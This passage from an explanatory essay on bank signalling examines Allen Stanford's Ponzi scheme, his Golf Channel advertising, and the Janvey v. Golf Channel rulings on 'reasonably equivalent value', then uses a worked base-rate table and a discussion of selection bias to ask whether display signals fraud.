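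### Stanford International Bank

For nearly two decades, the financier Allen Stanford ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, set out the undisputed facts in *Janvey v. Golf Channel* (2015). Stanford International Bank sold certificates of deposit (fixed-term savings) at exceptionally high interest rates through advisers at affiliated firms, in a group of more than 130 companies, and raised over $7 billion.

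In 2005 Stanford began promoting the bank to sports audiences because they included many rich people. It became the title sponsor of a professional golf tournament in Memphis. In October 2006 it signed a two-year contract with the Golf Channel, which broadcast the event, for 682 commercials a year and other publicity. It later renewed the contract for four more years and paid the channel at least $5.9 million in all.

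The US Securities and Exchange Commission uncovered the fraud and sued in February 2009. A federal court seized Stanford's assets and appointed a receiver, Ralph Janvey, to recover money for the victims. In 2012 a court sentenced Allen Stanford to 110 years in prison after his conviction on 13 of 14 counts of conspiracy, wire fraud and mail fraud, as Courthouse News reported.

The Fifth Circuit treats a Ponzi scheme as insolvent from the start, so the bank had no profits of its own to spend, and its investors paid for the golf advertising. The advertising still cost Allen Stanford something, since he couldn't keep the stolen money he spent on it. But $5.9 million is about 84 cents for every $1,000 that the scheme raised. If the commercials brought in even a thousandth of the deposits, they more than covered their cost.

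Stanford's spending on advertising was also completely sunk, because nobody can resell a commercial that has aired. That made it a purer case of money burning than a bank building with offices to let. It still could not serve as a bond, because Stanford could recover the money at once from new deposits.

Repeat business favours a good restaurant over a poor one because a diner knows after one visit whether the food is bad, but it helped Stanford's fraud. Some of his early investors received exactly the returns they had been promised, so they had good reason to come back and to recommend the bank. The bank's poor quality became visible only when the scheme collapsed.

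It is less certain that anyone took the commercials as a signal, since the bank planned to make wealthy people aware of its brand. The case shows that a fraud could easily afford this kind of display, but it doesn't show that the display deceived the victims.

### Did the advertising have value?

In 2011 the receiver sued the Golf Channel for the $5.9 million. Texas law lets creditors recover payments that a debtor made to defraud them, and the courts presume this intent if the debtor was running a Ponzi scheme. The recipient can keep the money if it proves that it acted in good faith and gave "reasonably equivalent value" in return. The Golf Channel had not known about the fraud and had charged a market price, so the remaining dispute was over what counted as value.

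The trial court valued the airtime at what any advertiser would have paid for it and found for the channel. In March 2015 the Fifth Circuit instead took the creditors' point of view and ordered the channel to return the money. To the creditors, the airtime was worth nothing or less, because each new deposit added a debt that the bank could never honestly repay.

The channel asked for a rehearing. In June 2015 the Fifth Circuit withdrew its decision and asked the Texas Supreme Court how to read the state's law. Under an official comment on the model statute, anything without use to creditors does not count as value, but the Texas statute also defines reasonably equivalent value in terms of market prices. The Fifth Circuit acknowledged that its own approach might make many ordinary services legally worthless even though the supplier had provided them in good faith.

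The Texas Supreme Court ruled for Golf Channel in April 2016. *Golf Channel gets out of the rough* quotes the central holding that value "must be determined objectively at the time of the transfer". Justia's *Janvey v. Golf Channel, Inc. (Opinion)* explains that the value of the commercials did not depend on whether a legitimate business or a fraud bought them. A supplier passes the court's test if it fully performs a lawful contract at a fair market price, provides something of objective value, and does so in the ordinary course of its business. The advertising counted as value even though it only used up Stanford's assets, because another buyer would have paid for the same airtime.

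In *Janvey v. Golf Channel* (2016), the Fifth Circuit accepted this answer and let the channel keep the money. It added that its different reading of value still applied under federal bankruptcy law and Washington state law, so a broadcaster in the same position might lose under those laws.

The Fifth Circuit's original view is closer to the economics, because advertising for a fraud harms the people who end up paying for it. But making the channel repay would have done little to restore the signal. The money would have gone to the creditors, leaving the fraudster's own costs unchanged. Broadcasters would have had to charge for the risk. If one client in a hundred were a fraud and the channel had to refund its payments, the channel could cover the loss by charging everyone, including honest banks, about 1% more. The rule would deter frauds only if broadcasters could recognise them and turn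 them away.

### What famous cases leave out

Either Stanford's bank or West Town's building is enough to show that unsound banks can afford display. Judging whether display is a good or bad sign about a bank also requires knowing how often honest banks do the same, which a list of frauds can't show.

Suppose there are 1,000 banks, of which 10 are frauds, and five of the frauds sponsor sport.

| Honest banks that sponsor sport | Chance that a sponsor is a fraud | Chance that a non-sponsor is a fraud |
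|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

In the first row, sponsorship is a warning, and in the second it is mildly reassuring. The frauds are the same in both.

Even a list of frauds is biased, because it favours the famous ones. A scheme that advertises on television reaches more victims and makes a better story than one that spreads quietly through a church or a golf club. Suppose five of ten frauds sponsored sport, and the public hears about four of those five but only one of the others. Then 80% of the famous frauds are sponsors, compared with half of all frauds.

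The surviving buildings also have a selection problem. Forgotten Chicago could identify only 64 surviving neighbourhood banks from 1893 to 1933. Owners have turned some old banks into restaurants and churches, and have demolished many others. Banks that rented a shopfront left nothing for an architectural historian to find, so a study of whether plain banks failed more often would have to start from the licensing records instead of the surviving buildings.
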